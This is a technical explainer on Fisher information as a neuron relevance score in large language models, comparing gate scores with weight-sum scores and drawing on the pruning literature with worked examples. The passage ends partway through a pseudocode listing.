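# Fisher information scores for identifying neuron relevance in large language models

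## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does Fisher information measure?

Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, measures how strongly a probability distribution changes when one of its parameters changes slightly. A large language model computes a probability distribution over the possible next words of a text, and the model's weights are the parameters of that distribution. Researchers can therefore compute the Fisher information of any weight and, with a little more work, of a neuron, which is a small unit of computation in one of the model's layers. To find the neurons relevant to a task such as translation or arithmetic, they score every neuron by its Fisher information on examples of the task and treat the highest-scoring neurons as the relevant ones.

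Fisher information is appealing largely because it takes far less computation than the direct way to find out whether a neuron matters, which is to remove it and see how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model behind a given behaviour, points out that removal takes a separate run of the model for every neuron. Fisher information is instead built from derivatives, and one backward pass through the model yields the derivatives for all neurons at once. Whether it supports the conclusions researchers draw from it depends on what exactly it measures and what they mean by a neuron.

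### Neurons and the feed-forward layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit, $z_k$, for each token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice: an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on that position alone. In its plain form the feed-forward block computes

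$$a = \sigma(x W_{\text{in}}), \qquad h = a\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the position, with $d_{\text{model}}$ coordinates. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns it into a longer vector with $d_{\text{ffn}}$ coordinates, the function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a vector with $d_{\text{model}}$ coordinates. A common choice of $\sigma$ is GeLU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.

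A neuron is one coordinate of the intermediate vector $a$, together with the weights that lead into it and out of it. Its activation is the number $a_j$ that it outputs at one token position. One can write the block neuron by neuron:

$$a_j = \sigma(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j), \qquad h = \sum_j a_j\, w^{\text{out}}_j,$$

where $w^{\text{in}}_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. So the incoming weights fix the inputs on which the neuron is active, and the outgoing weights fix what its activity does further on, which is also how *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) divides the work between them. (Many papers write the vector on the other side of the matrix, and then rows and columns change places. Zhang and colleagues give the matrix shapes of one convention and the row and column labels of the other.) In the smallest GPT-2 model,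 $d_{\text{model}}$ is 768 and $d_{\text{ffn}}$ is 3,072, so that each of its 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, plus a bias.

Many newer models use a gated form of the block, of which SwiGLU is the best-known variant:

$$h = \big(\text{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x W_{\text{in}})\big)\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(u)$ is $u$ times the sigmoid of $u$. A neuron is still one coordinate of the intermediate vector, but it now has two sets of incoming weights, and its activation is the product of two terms. This gate is a trained part of the model, whereas the gate in "gate score" is a hypothetical multiplier on a neuron's activation that we can compute the Fisher information of.

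*TinyStories* (2023), which uses "neuron" in this sense, examined which tokens in a collection of children's stories most strongly activated individual neurons in a one-million-parameter model. One neuron was most active on pronouns that were the subject of their sentence, another on the action in the sentence, and a third only on adjectives. These results describe the inputs that activate each neuron, but they don't show whether removing the adjective neuron, for example, would change the model's predictions. Fisher information bears on that second question.

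Papers define "neuron" differently. In *Compressing What Matters* (2026), a neuron is the inner product of the input with one weight vector, before any non-linear function, so every weight matrix counts as a layer of neurons, including those in the attention block. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines a neuron as a single row or column of the model's parameter matrices. It calls a neuron "activated" when setting those parameters to zero changes the model's output embedding by more than a threshold, which has little to do with the usual meaning of activation. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) uses the broadest definition, in which any single output dimension of any component is a neuron. By this definition, the BERT base model has 768 neurons per layer output and 64 per attention head. These differences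 matter when comparing results, because the percentage of a model's neurons said to carry a language or skill depends on how many things are counted as neurons. The units also differ in structure, since a row of an attention matrix doesn't have outgoing weights of its own the way a feed-forward neuron does.

### The log-likelihood gradient

Fix a context, and let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $y$ as the next one. Here $\theta$ is a single parameter, with everything else in the model held still. The log-likelihood gradient is

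$$g(y) = \frac{d}{d\theta} \log p_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{p_\theta(y)} \frac{d p_\theta(y)}{d\theta}.$$

$g(y)$ is a relative rate of change. If $g(y) = 2$, then raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises the probability of $y$ by about 2% of its current value. Each token in the vocabulary has its own $g(y)$, and unless all of them are zero, some must be positive and some negative, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

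The gains and losses balance exactly. If one draws the next token from the model's own distribution, the mean of the log-likelihood gradient is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g(y) = \sum_y \frac{d p_\theta(y)}{d\theta} = \frac{d}{d\theta} \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\, 1 = 0.$$

*An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) writes out the same proof with integrals. Exchanging the derivative and the integral requires some conditions for continuous quantities, but with a finite vocabulary the integral becomes a sum, so the derivatives only have to exist.

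The mean gradient is guaranteed to be zero only for tokens sampled from the model. Text written by people follows different probabilities, so its mean gradient is generally not zero. If it were always zero, training could not start, because training works by moving the model's parameters in the direction of that mean gradient.

Fisher information is the variance of the log-likelihood gradient. Because the mean is zero, the variance is the same as the expected square:

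$$F(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g(y)^2.$$

A parameter has high Fisher information if changing it causes large relative changes in token probabilities, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it. The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, not the correct continuation of the text.

### Why it approximates the KL divergence

A variance is an odd thing to use as a measure of sensitivity, and the definition alone does not make the connection obvious. *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference* (2026) complains about this on behalf of statistics generally. The variance describes the spread of the gradient at one value of $\theta$, whereas what makes the quantity an *information* is a comparison of $\theta$ with its neighbours. That comparison sits in the second derivative, and one gets to it by differentiating the zero-mean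 identity once more:

$$0 = \frac{d}{d\theta} \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g(y)^2 + \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g'(y).$$

The first sum on the right is $F(\theta)$, so the expected second derivative of the log-probability is $-F(\theta)$. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) derives this result as one case of a more general identity.

Now change $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$ and ask how far the new distribution lies from the old one. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, the average difference in log-probability between the two distributions, with tokens drawn from one of them. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Expanding $\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y)$ in powers of $\delta$ gives

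$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\big[\log p_\theta(y) - \log p_{\theta+\delta}(y)\big]$$

$$= -\delta \underbrace{\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g(y)}_{0} \; - \; \frac{\delta^2}{2} \underbrace{\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, g'(y)}_{-F(\theta)} \; + \; \dots \; \approx \; \tfrac{1}{2} F(\theta)\, \delta^2.$$

The first-order term vanishes because of the zero mean, leaving half the Fisher information times the squared change. The KL divergence is not symmetric in its two arguments, but Martens (2014) notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the second-order term is the same in either order, so the order doesn't matter for small changes.

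Fisher information is used as a relevance score because this property lets us predict the effect of an intervention from gradients. If we change a parameter by $\delta$, the model's output distribution will move by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F\delta^2$. This prediction is for small $\delta$, and removing a neuron altogether may not be a small change.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, A and B, and that the model gives A the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid of a single number $z$. (This is what softmax comes to with two tokens, where $z$ is the difference between their logits.) The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so the log-likelihood gradient is $1-p$ for token A and $-p$ for token B. The mean is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$, as it has to be, and the Fisher information of $z$ is

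$$F(z) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

That is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times less. The same small change in $z$ therefore shifts the distribution much more when the model's prediction is uncertain than when it is nearly certain.

The approximation is accurate for small changes in $z$. If $z$ rises by 0.1 from $p = 0.5$, the formula predicts a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.00125$, which matches the exact value to three significant figures. Large changes produce larger errors. Raising $z$ from 0 to 4.6 takes $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and the formula predicts a divergence of about 2.6, while the true value is 1.6. For the reverse change, from 0.99 to 0.5, the formula predicts 0.10 and the true value is 0.64. The formula can therefore err in either direction, and it underestimates the divergence when the model starts out confident, here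 by a factor of six.

In the confident case, where $p = 0.99$, the gradient is 0.01 for token A and $-0.99$ for token B. When these are squared and weighted by the tokens' probabilities, token B supplies 99 per cent of the Fisher information, although the model would produce it only once in a hundred draws. The result therefore depends on whether the tokens in the average come from the model or from a dataset. If the answer in the dataset is always A, the average is 0.0001 instead of 0.0099. The average over a dataset's outputs is called the empirical Fisher.

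Fisher information also depends on which quantity is treated as the parameter. If the parameter is $p$ instead of $z$, the Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.99$, so the order is the reverse of that for $z$. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives this version, in which the information is inversely proportional to the variance of the outcome. The two results are consistent because a change of 0.005 in $p$ is negligible at 0.5, but at 0.99 an increase of that size halves the probability of the other token and a decrease raises it by half. Fisher information is always measured on a particular parameter's own scale, so using it to compare two parameters assumes that a one-unit change means something comparable in both.

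### Whole vocabularies and whole networks

With a full vocabulary the calculation is much the same. A parameter deep in the network affects the next-token probabilities only through the logits, and the chain rule then gives

$$F(\theta) = \text{Var}_{y \sim p}\!\left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

the variance, over tokens weighted by the model's probabilities, of how fast each token's logit moves with $\theta$. A parameter that raised every logit equally would have zero Fisher information, however fast it raised them, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. And if one token has nearly all the probability, the variance is small almost whatever the parameter does. Martens gives the general form of this chain rule, in which the Fisher matrix of the output distribution stands between two copies of the derivatives of the network's output.

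The calculation so far covers one context. Fisher information for a network averages over many contexts $x$, so its definition contains an outer average over inputs, which the researcher chooses, and an inner average over outputs, which the model supplies. Choosing inputs from a particular task makes the measurement specific to that task. If a parameter shifts $z$ at the same rate in two contexts, one with $p = 0.5$ and one with $p = 0.99$, the average is about 0.13, and the context with $p = 0.5$ accounts for 96 per cent of it.

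For a model with $n$ parameters, Fisher information is an $n \times n$ matrix $F$ whose entry $(i,j)$ is the expected product of the gradients for parameters $i$ and $j$. The KL divergence is then approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$, where $d$ is the vector of parameter changes. For a model with a billion weights, $F$ has $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to compute in practice, so people compute only the diagonal. This diagonal Fisher has one number per parameter and ignores interactions between parameters.

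### From statistics to the weights of neural networks

Fisher information is named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who developed it in the 1920s as part of his theory of estimation. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) notes that this use of "information" predates Claude Shannon's information theory. Fisher wanted to know how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. Information adds up over independent observations, and the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least one divided by the total. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the total is 400, so any unbiased estimate of the probability of heads has a standard deviation of at least 0.05. The observed fraction of heads achieves this minimum.

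Although a language model's parameters are known and don't need to be estimated, the older meaning of Fisher information is still useful. If a parameter has high Fisher information, a small change to it can be detected from relatively few samples of the model's output. In the example above, where raising $z$ by 0.1 produced a divergence of 0.00125, an observer would need about 2,400 sampled tokens before the evidence favoured the version of the model that generated them by a typical factor of 20.

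Later mathematicians, working in the field now called information geometry, used the Fisher matrix to measure distance between probability distributions. Shun-ichi Amari brought the idea into machine learning in the 1990s with natural gradient descent, a training method that uses Fisher information to update a model's weights rather than to rank them. As Martens explains, the method measures the size of each step by how much the model's distribution changes, not by how much its weights change.

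The ranking came with elastic weight consolidation, a method from DeepMind for training one network on several tasks in turn, published as a journal article in 2017. Networks that learn a second task tend to lose the first. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, countered this by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task B:

$$\text{penalty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda \sum_k F_k\, \big(w_k - w_k^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

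Here $w_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $w_k^{\text{old}}$ is its value after training on the old task A, $F_k$ is its diagonal Fisher entry on that task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty discourages each weight from moving away from its old value, and it grows fastest for the weights with the highest Fisher information. Apart from $\lambda$, the penalty is the KL approximation without the interactions between weights, so each weight's term roughly measures how much its movement would change the network's behaviour on task A. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, justifies the choice in the same way.

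The method worked on the problems that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried. They built a series of tasks from a dataset of handwritten digits by rearranging the pixels of every image in a fixed random order, with a different order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equal springs on all weights preserved the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the next one properly. With springs weighted by Fisher information, the network could retain the first task and learn the next. They also compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of tasks to see whether the tasks depended on the same weights. When only a few pixels were shuffled, the tasks depended on the same weights throughout the network. With heavy shuffling, the overlap was low in the early layers and high near the output. This makes sense because the images then looked entirely different,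 while the ten possible answers stayed the same.

Today's task rankings developed partly from that comparison, and the evidence for it is decent. The evidence concerns single weights in small image classifiers and in networks that played Atari games. It shows that Fisher information works better than treating all weights alike, which is a weak baseline, and it doesn't establish that the same holds for neurons in language models.

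### Three things called a score

The word "score" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In statistics, it means the gradient of the log-likelihood, before any squaring or averaging. Statisticians sometimes call this gradient the "Fisher score", and machine learning textbooks such as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) call it the "score function". In applied work, a score is any number used to rank things. *SynSAM*, a paper on segmenting medical images, uses "Fisher Information score" for a parameter's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix.

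"Fisher information" also has a second meaning. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes the statistical version from one used in information theory and the study of differential equations, which takes the derivative with respect to the data point and involves no parameter. Work on next-token probabilities needs the statistical version because tokens are discrete, so one cannot differentiate with respect to them.

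The most troublesome case is the discriminant ratio, which some papers that select neurons also call the "Fisher score". It comes from Fisher's work on classification and is not Fisher information. It equals the variance between a neuron's average activations on two or more classes of examples, divided by the variance of its activations within the classes. Suppose that half the examples are French and half are English, and that a neuron's activation averages 2 on the French text and 0 on the English text, with a variance of 0.1 within each. The variance between the averages is 1, so the ratio is 10, which is high. If all of the neuron's outgoing weights are then set to zero, the ratio is still 10, because the activations have not changed. But changing the neuron's activation no longer changes any output probability, so the Fisher information with respect to that activation is zero.

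## How does Fisher information become one number per neuron?

Fisher information is defined for parameters, and a neuron has many. The diagonal Fisher of a neuron in the smallest GPT-2 model is a list of 1,537 numbers, but ranking neurons requires one number for each. Researchers get that number in two ways. Some add a gate, a single parameter that multiplies the neuron's activation, and compute the gate's Fisher information. Others compute the Fisher information of the neuron's existing weights and add it up. Papers tend to call either result an importance score, although the two can rank the same neurons very differently.

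### The gate score

Put a gate $m_j$ on every neuron of a feed-forward block, so that the block's output at token position $t$ becomes

$$h_t = \sum_j m_j\, a_{tj}\, w^{\text{out}}_j .$$

All gates equal 1, which leaves the model as it was. Setting $m_j$ to 0 removes neuron $j$ at every position at once. Now take one example, meaning a context together with an output $y$, which may be a single token or a whole continuation. The gate affects $\log p(y)$ only through the block's outputs, so we need the gradient with respect to those:

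$$u_t = \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial h_t}.$$

The block adds $h_t$ to the vector that runs through all the layers, which people call the residual stream. So $u_t$ is also the gradient in the residual stream just after the block. A small change in $m_j$ moves $h_t$ by that change times $a_{tj} w^{\text{out}}_j$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial m_j} = \sum_t a_{tj}\,\big(w^{\text{out}}_j \cdot u_t\big).$$

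The dot product is itself a derivative. Raising the activation $a_{tj}$ a little moves $h_t$ along the neuron's output vector, so $w^{\text{out}}_j \cdot u_t$ equals $\partial \log p(y) / \partial a_{tj}$. Hence

$$g_j(y) = \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial m_j} = \sum_t a_{tj}\, \frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a_{tj}} .$$

This is activation times gradient, summed over token positions. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, a method for steering language models by rescaling their neurons, prove the same identity and add a third form of it: the gate's gradient equals the neuron's outgoing weights dotted with their own gradient. The gate score is the mean of the square over examples,

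$$G_j = \text{mean over examples of } g_j(y)^2,$$

and if the outputs come from the model itself, $G_j$ is the Fisher information of the gate.

Summing over positions before squaring can give a different score from squaring first. Suppose that activation times gradient is $+0.5$ at one position and $-0.5$ at another. The sum is 0, and so is its square, because the effects of weakening the neuron at both positions cancel. Squaring first would give 0.5, which is right for a neuron with a separate gate at each position, but not for one that we mean to remove from the whole text. Different examples don't cancel, because their gradients are squared before averaging. A neuron with a gate gradient of $+0.5$ on one example and $-0.5$ on the next scores 0.25, the same as if both were positive, so the score doesn't show the gradient's sign.

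Removing the neuron changes its gate by 1, so the KL approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}F\delta^2$ predicts a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}G_j$. Because a change of 1 means complete removal for every gate in the model, gate scores can be compared across neurons.

### A neuron that adds 1 to a logit

In the earlier model with two tokens, where $p$ is the sigmoid of $z$, suppose that one neuron adds 1 to $z$, and that $z = 0$ and $p = 0.5$ with the neuron in place. With a gate $m$ on the neuron, $z = m - 1$. Because $z$ changes by the same amount as $m$, the gate has the same Fisher information as $z$, which is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The predicted divergence on removal is 0.125. When we remove the neuron, $z$ falls to $-1$ and $p$ to 0.269, and the true divergence is 0.120. The prediction is off by 4 per cent.

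A neuron that adds $c$ to the logit has a gate score of $c^2 p(1-p)$, which is 6.25 for $c = 5$ at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 for $c = 1$ at $p = 0.99$. The predicted divergence is again too high in the first case (3.1 against 1.8) and too low in the second (0.005 against 0.007). The scores still rank these three neurons correctly.

### Gates in the pruning literature

Gates come from pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Michael Mozer. In the late 1980s, he attached a gate with value 1 to each unit and used the gate's average negative gradient, without squaring, as the unit's relevance. Soon afterwards, Yann LeCun and colleagues ranked individual weights by the squared weight times the second derivative of the loss.

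Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) took the step from there to Fisher information in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*. They wanted to shrink an image network that predicts where people will look in a picture. Their unit was a feature map, the output of one filter at every location in the image. The gate's gradient is therefore a sum over locations, which correspond to token positions in text. Their pruning signal was half the mean square of that gradient.

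The paper derives the score twice. The main text expands the loss on the data to second order in the gate. It drops the first-order term, on the grounds that training has brought it close to zero, and replaces the second derivative with the average squared gradient, which requires the model's probabilities to be close to those of the data. (Keeping the first-order term made pruning worse.) The appendix starts from the KL divergence between the original and the pruned model. There the first-order term is exactly zero, and the derivation doesn't assume that the model fits the data until the last step, which replaces the model's own answers with the data's. I would rely on the appendix version for language models, because relevance concerns what the model does, whether or not it does it well.

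Molchanov and colleagues derived nearly the same formula from the squared change in loss, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) credits them with starting a line of first-order pruning criteria. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, brought the gate score to transformers, with one gate for each feed-forward neuron and each attention head. BERT base has 110 million weights but needs only about 37,000 gates. Kwon and colleagues say that having so few gates let them use a small sample, typically one or two thousand examples, without overfitting.

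### The weight-sum score

The alternative leaves the neuron as it is and uses the diagonal Fisher of its weights. Start with the outgoing weights, at a single token position. The neuron adds $a_j w^{\text{out}}_j$ to the residual stream, so the gradient with respect to the outgoing weights is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial w^{\text{out}}_j} = a_j\, u,$$

a vector with one entry per weight. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives

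$$\sum_k \big(a_j u_k\big)^2 = a_j^2\, \lVert u \rVert^2 ,$$

the squared activation times the squared length of the gradient in the residual stream. The neuron's output vector has dropped out altogether. It makes no difference to this number whether the neuron writes in a direction that affects the output or in one that doesn't.

All the neurons in a layer share the same $u$ at a given position, so for one example with one position, the outgoing part of the weight-sum score ranks them only by the size of their activations. Averaging over examples changes this only by giving more weight to examples where $u$ is long. With several positions, the formula becomes $\lVert \sum_t a_{tj} u_t \rVert^2$, which still doesn't include the neuron's output vector.

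The incoming weights behave differently. In a plain feed-forward block, their gradient at one position is $\sigma'(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j)\,(w^{\text{out}}_j \cdot u)\, x$, and the squares add up to

$$\sigma'(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j)^2\, \big(w^{\text{out}}_j \cdot u\big)^2\, \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

A weight-sum over all of a neuron's weights adds the Fisher information of its incoming weights, which depends on the neuron's output vector, to that of its outgoing weights, which doesn't. The incoming part can also be positive for a neuron that contributes nothing. GeLU is zero at an input of zero, but its slope there is 0.5, so a neuron with exactly that input has a gate gradient of zero while its incoming weights can still have positive Fisher information.

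Take a neuron with activation 2, output vector $(1, 0)$ and gradient $(0, 3)$ in a residual stream with two coordinates. The gate's gradient is $2 \times (1,0)\cdot(0,3) = 0$, so the gate score is 0. The gradient of the outgoing weights is $(0, 6)$, so the weight-sum score is 36. (The incoming weights add nothing, because the dot product is zero. If two tokens are equally likely, the gradient for the other one is $(0,-3)$, with the same squares, so 0 and 36 are also the averages over the model's outputs.)

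Both numbers are correct. The gate score measures whether the neuron's present contribution matters, and the weight-sum score measures whether changing its weights would. The neuron writes along the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, so to first order, removing the neuron would change nothing. But if training moved its second outgoing weight from 0 to 0.1, the log-probability of the output would rise by about 0.6. The gate score is therefore the one to use for choosing neurons to switch off. The weight-sum score is the more natural choice for deciding which neurons to fine-tune, or which to protect while the model learns something else.

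One can also read both scores off the same matrix. Let $F^{(j)}$ be the full Fisher matrix of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights, interactions included. Since the gate's gradient is $w^{\text{out}}_j$ dotted with the gradient of those weights,

$$G_j = \big(w^{\text{out}}_j\big)^{\!\top} F^{(j)}\, w^{\text{out}}_j, \qquad \text{outgoing weight-sum} = \text{trace of } F^{(j)} .$$

The gate score is twice the KL divergence that the approximation gives for shrinking the whole output vector to zero. The trace describes the effect of a random change instead. If we add independent noise with variance $s^2$ to every outgoing weight, the expected divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$ times the trace. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an expected divergence of about 0.0018.

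By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gate score is at most the outgoing weight-sum multiplied by the squared length of the neuron's output vector, so a neuron whose outgoing weights have no Fisher information also has a gate score of zero. At a single position, the ratio of the gate score to this bound is the squared cosine of the angle between the output vector and the gradient. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/768, so a neuron can have a large weight-sum score and a negligible gate score.

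### What rescaling does to each score

Theis and colleagues also tried two simpler rankings, by average activation and by average weight size, and both did badly. Their explanation also applies to the weight-sum score. With the activation function ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. The neuron's activation is multiplied by $c$, but the network still computes the same function.

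The gate score stays the same because it depends only on the product of the activation and the output vector. The outgoing weight-sum grows by $c^2$ and the incoming one shrinks by $c^2$. With $c = 10$, the weight-sum score of 36 in the example becomes 3,600, even though the model computes the same function. Under the noise interpretation, the score rises because the outgoing weight is now 0.1 instead of 1, so noise of a fixed size is ten times larger relative to the weight.

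This rescaling works only approximately with GeLU, but it is exact with SwiGLU. In a SwiGLU block the activation is a product of two terms, one of which is $x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j$. Multiplying $w^{\text{in}}_j$ by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the function unchanged, even for negative $c$. So in most current models a neuron's weight-sum score depends partly on a scale that can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

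Multiplying each weight's Fisher entry by the square of the weight before adding makes the score unaffected by rescaling, but still leaves out interactions between weights of the same neuron. Theis and colleagues use this form for single weights, where half of $w_k^2 F_k$ is the predicted increase in loss from setting weight $k$ to zero. The table compares the three scores for a neuron with activation 2 at one position, counting only outgoing weights.

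| Score | $w=(1,0)$, $u=(3,0)$ | $w=(1,0)$, $u=(0,3)$ | $w=(1,1)$, $u=(3,-3)$ | Rescaling by $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: $a^2 (w \cdot u)^2$ | 36 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Weight-sum: $a^2 \lVert u \rVert^2$ | 36 | 36 | 72 | multiplied by $c^2$ |
| Weight-sum with squared weights: $a^2 \sum_k w_k^2 u_k^2$ | 36 | 0 | 72 | no change |

When $w=(1,1)$, only the gate score reflects the fact that the outgoing weights' individual effects are opposite and cancel to first order when the whole neuron is removed.

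Molchanov and colleagues tested versions of the scores in the first and last rows by switching off filters in image classifiers one at a time and recording the squared change in loss. They then compared each score's ranking of the filters with the ranking by measured change. In ResNet-101, the rank correlation across all layers was 0.965 for gates, 0.874 for the sum of (gradient × weight)² over each filter's incoming weights, and 0.587 for weight size. Within single layers, the correlation averaged 0.870 for gates and 0.740 for the sums over weights, so part of the overall agreement comes from capturing differences between layers.

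These results support gates well, with two qualifications. First, these gate scores averaged the gradient over a batch of images before squaring it, so gradients from different images could cancel. Fisher information requires squaring each image's gradient separately, which lowered the overall correlation in ResNet-101 to 0.944. Squaring per image did slightly better than the batch version in DenseNet-201 and slightly worse in VGG11, where it only tied with the sum over weights. Second, the scores were compared with the loss, not the KL divergence that a Fisher score predicts.

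The position of the gate mattered more than any of this. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, moving the gate from after a batch normalization step to before it cut the correlation for one set of filters from 0.955 to 0.275. This is presumably because batch normalization divides each filter's output by its own standard deviation, so turning a filter down by 10 per cent before that step has almost no effect, while turning it off still does. An ordinary transformer doesn't normalize each feed-forward neuron separately, but the gate's position matters in any architecture where a later step undoes a small change.

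### Sum, mean or norm

Summing and averaging the Fisher entries rank the feed-forward neurons in a model identically, because every neuron has the same number of weights. The choice matters when units differ in size, for example when a ranking mixes neurons with attention heads or compares whole layers. Summing then favours large units, while averaging favours small ones and reduces the influence of a few important weights when a unit has many unimportant ones.

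Other ways of combining the entries can change the ranking even among units of equal size. *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders* (Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues, 2023) scores each layer of BERT by the square root of the sum of its squared Fisher entries. Suppose two units have 100 weights each, and every entry is 1 in the first unit, while the second has a single entry of 50 and the rest are zero. The first unit scores higher under the sum, 100 to 50, but lower under the square-root rule, 10 to 50. Lodha and colleagues found that fine-tuning at most five top-scoring layers came within about 5 percentage points of fine-tuning the whole model on almost all of their tasks. They tested the rule on layers, so their result doesn't show whether it would pick out useful neurons.

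Another variant averages the gradients before combining them. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common neuron score that multiplies each weight by its mean gradient over the dataset, takes the absolute value, and adds up the results. This is not a Fisher score, because gradients of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the same derivation, the mean gradient should be approximately zero in a trained model, so the score ranks neurons by whatever small remainder is left. Molchanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they summed gradient times weight over a very large group of weights and then squared the sum. The result correlated very little with the true effect of removal.

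*Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (Hua, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives indirect evidence of how much is lost by replacing a neuron's list of entries with a single number. The paper compresses BERT by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, using Fisher information to decide which weights the product should reproduce most accurately. An earlier method gave all the weights in a row the same importance, while this one keeps a separate value for every weight. (In $W_{\text{out}}$, as written here, a row is one neuron's outgoing weights.) Before any retraining, the average score over eight language tasks was 39.0 with no Fisher information, 58.2 with one value per row and 69.3 with one value per weight, compared with 85.4 for the uncompressed model. The row values therefore capture a good part of what matters, but not all of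 it. Retraining narrowed the gap between the two methods to less than a point, with averages of 83.6 for one value per row and 84.4 for one value per weight.

### How unevenly the scores are distributed

Fisher information is very unequally spread over a model's weights. Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024), in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, computed the diagonal for BERT, GPT-2 and T5 and found in each case that a tiny fraction of the parameters had by far the highest values, and that a minority of the layers held most of them. They then disturbed selected weights of BERT and plotted the loss. Disturbing the top 0.25 per cent distorted it about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent, whereas randomly chosen weights showed no consistent pattern. Since the top 40 per cent includes the top 0.25, the weights in between seem to have added little. (The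 parameter counts that they print next to these percentages don't match them, so I would trust the percentages only roughly.)

Results of this sort don't show that a few neurons matter, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for it. If the top 0.25 per cent of weights were scattered at random, a neuron with 1,536 weights would have about four of them, and most neurons would have similar sums. The neuron scores will be as lopsided as the weight scores only if those weights are concentrated in the same neurons. The experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that at least some of the inequality is within rows, between weights of the same neuron.

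Squaring the gate gradients makes gate scores uneven. A neuron whose gate gradient is typically ten times another's gets a hundred times its score. If the typical sizes of the gate gradients followed half of a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of neurons would account for 3.6 per cent of the total size but 8.4 per cent of the total score. A result such as "1 per cent of neurons hold 8 per cent of the Fisher information" can therefore come from an ordinary spread of gradient sizes.

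Some gate scores are close to zero. Wu and colleagues' method divides by the score, so a neuron with a tiny score could receive an enormous adjustment. To prevent this, they added the median score to every neuron's score before dividing. This step is unnecessary for only ranking neurons, but it is still useful to plot the scores on a logarithmic scale before choosing a cut-off such as the top 1 per cent, because there may be no gap between scores near the cut-off.

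### Computing the gate score

The procedure below follows the estimator of Wu and colleagues, which samples outputs from the model. If the code used the dataset's answers instead, it would compute the empirical Fisher of the gates.

```
inputs:  model with frozen weights
         prompts x_1 ... x_N from the task
         R, the number of continuations per prompt

for each feed-forward layer l:
    gate[l]  = vector of ones, one entry per neuron
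    total[l] = vector of zeros, one entry per neuron

for each prompt x:
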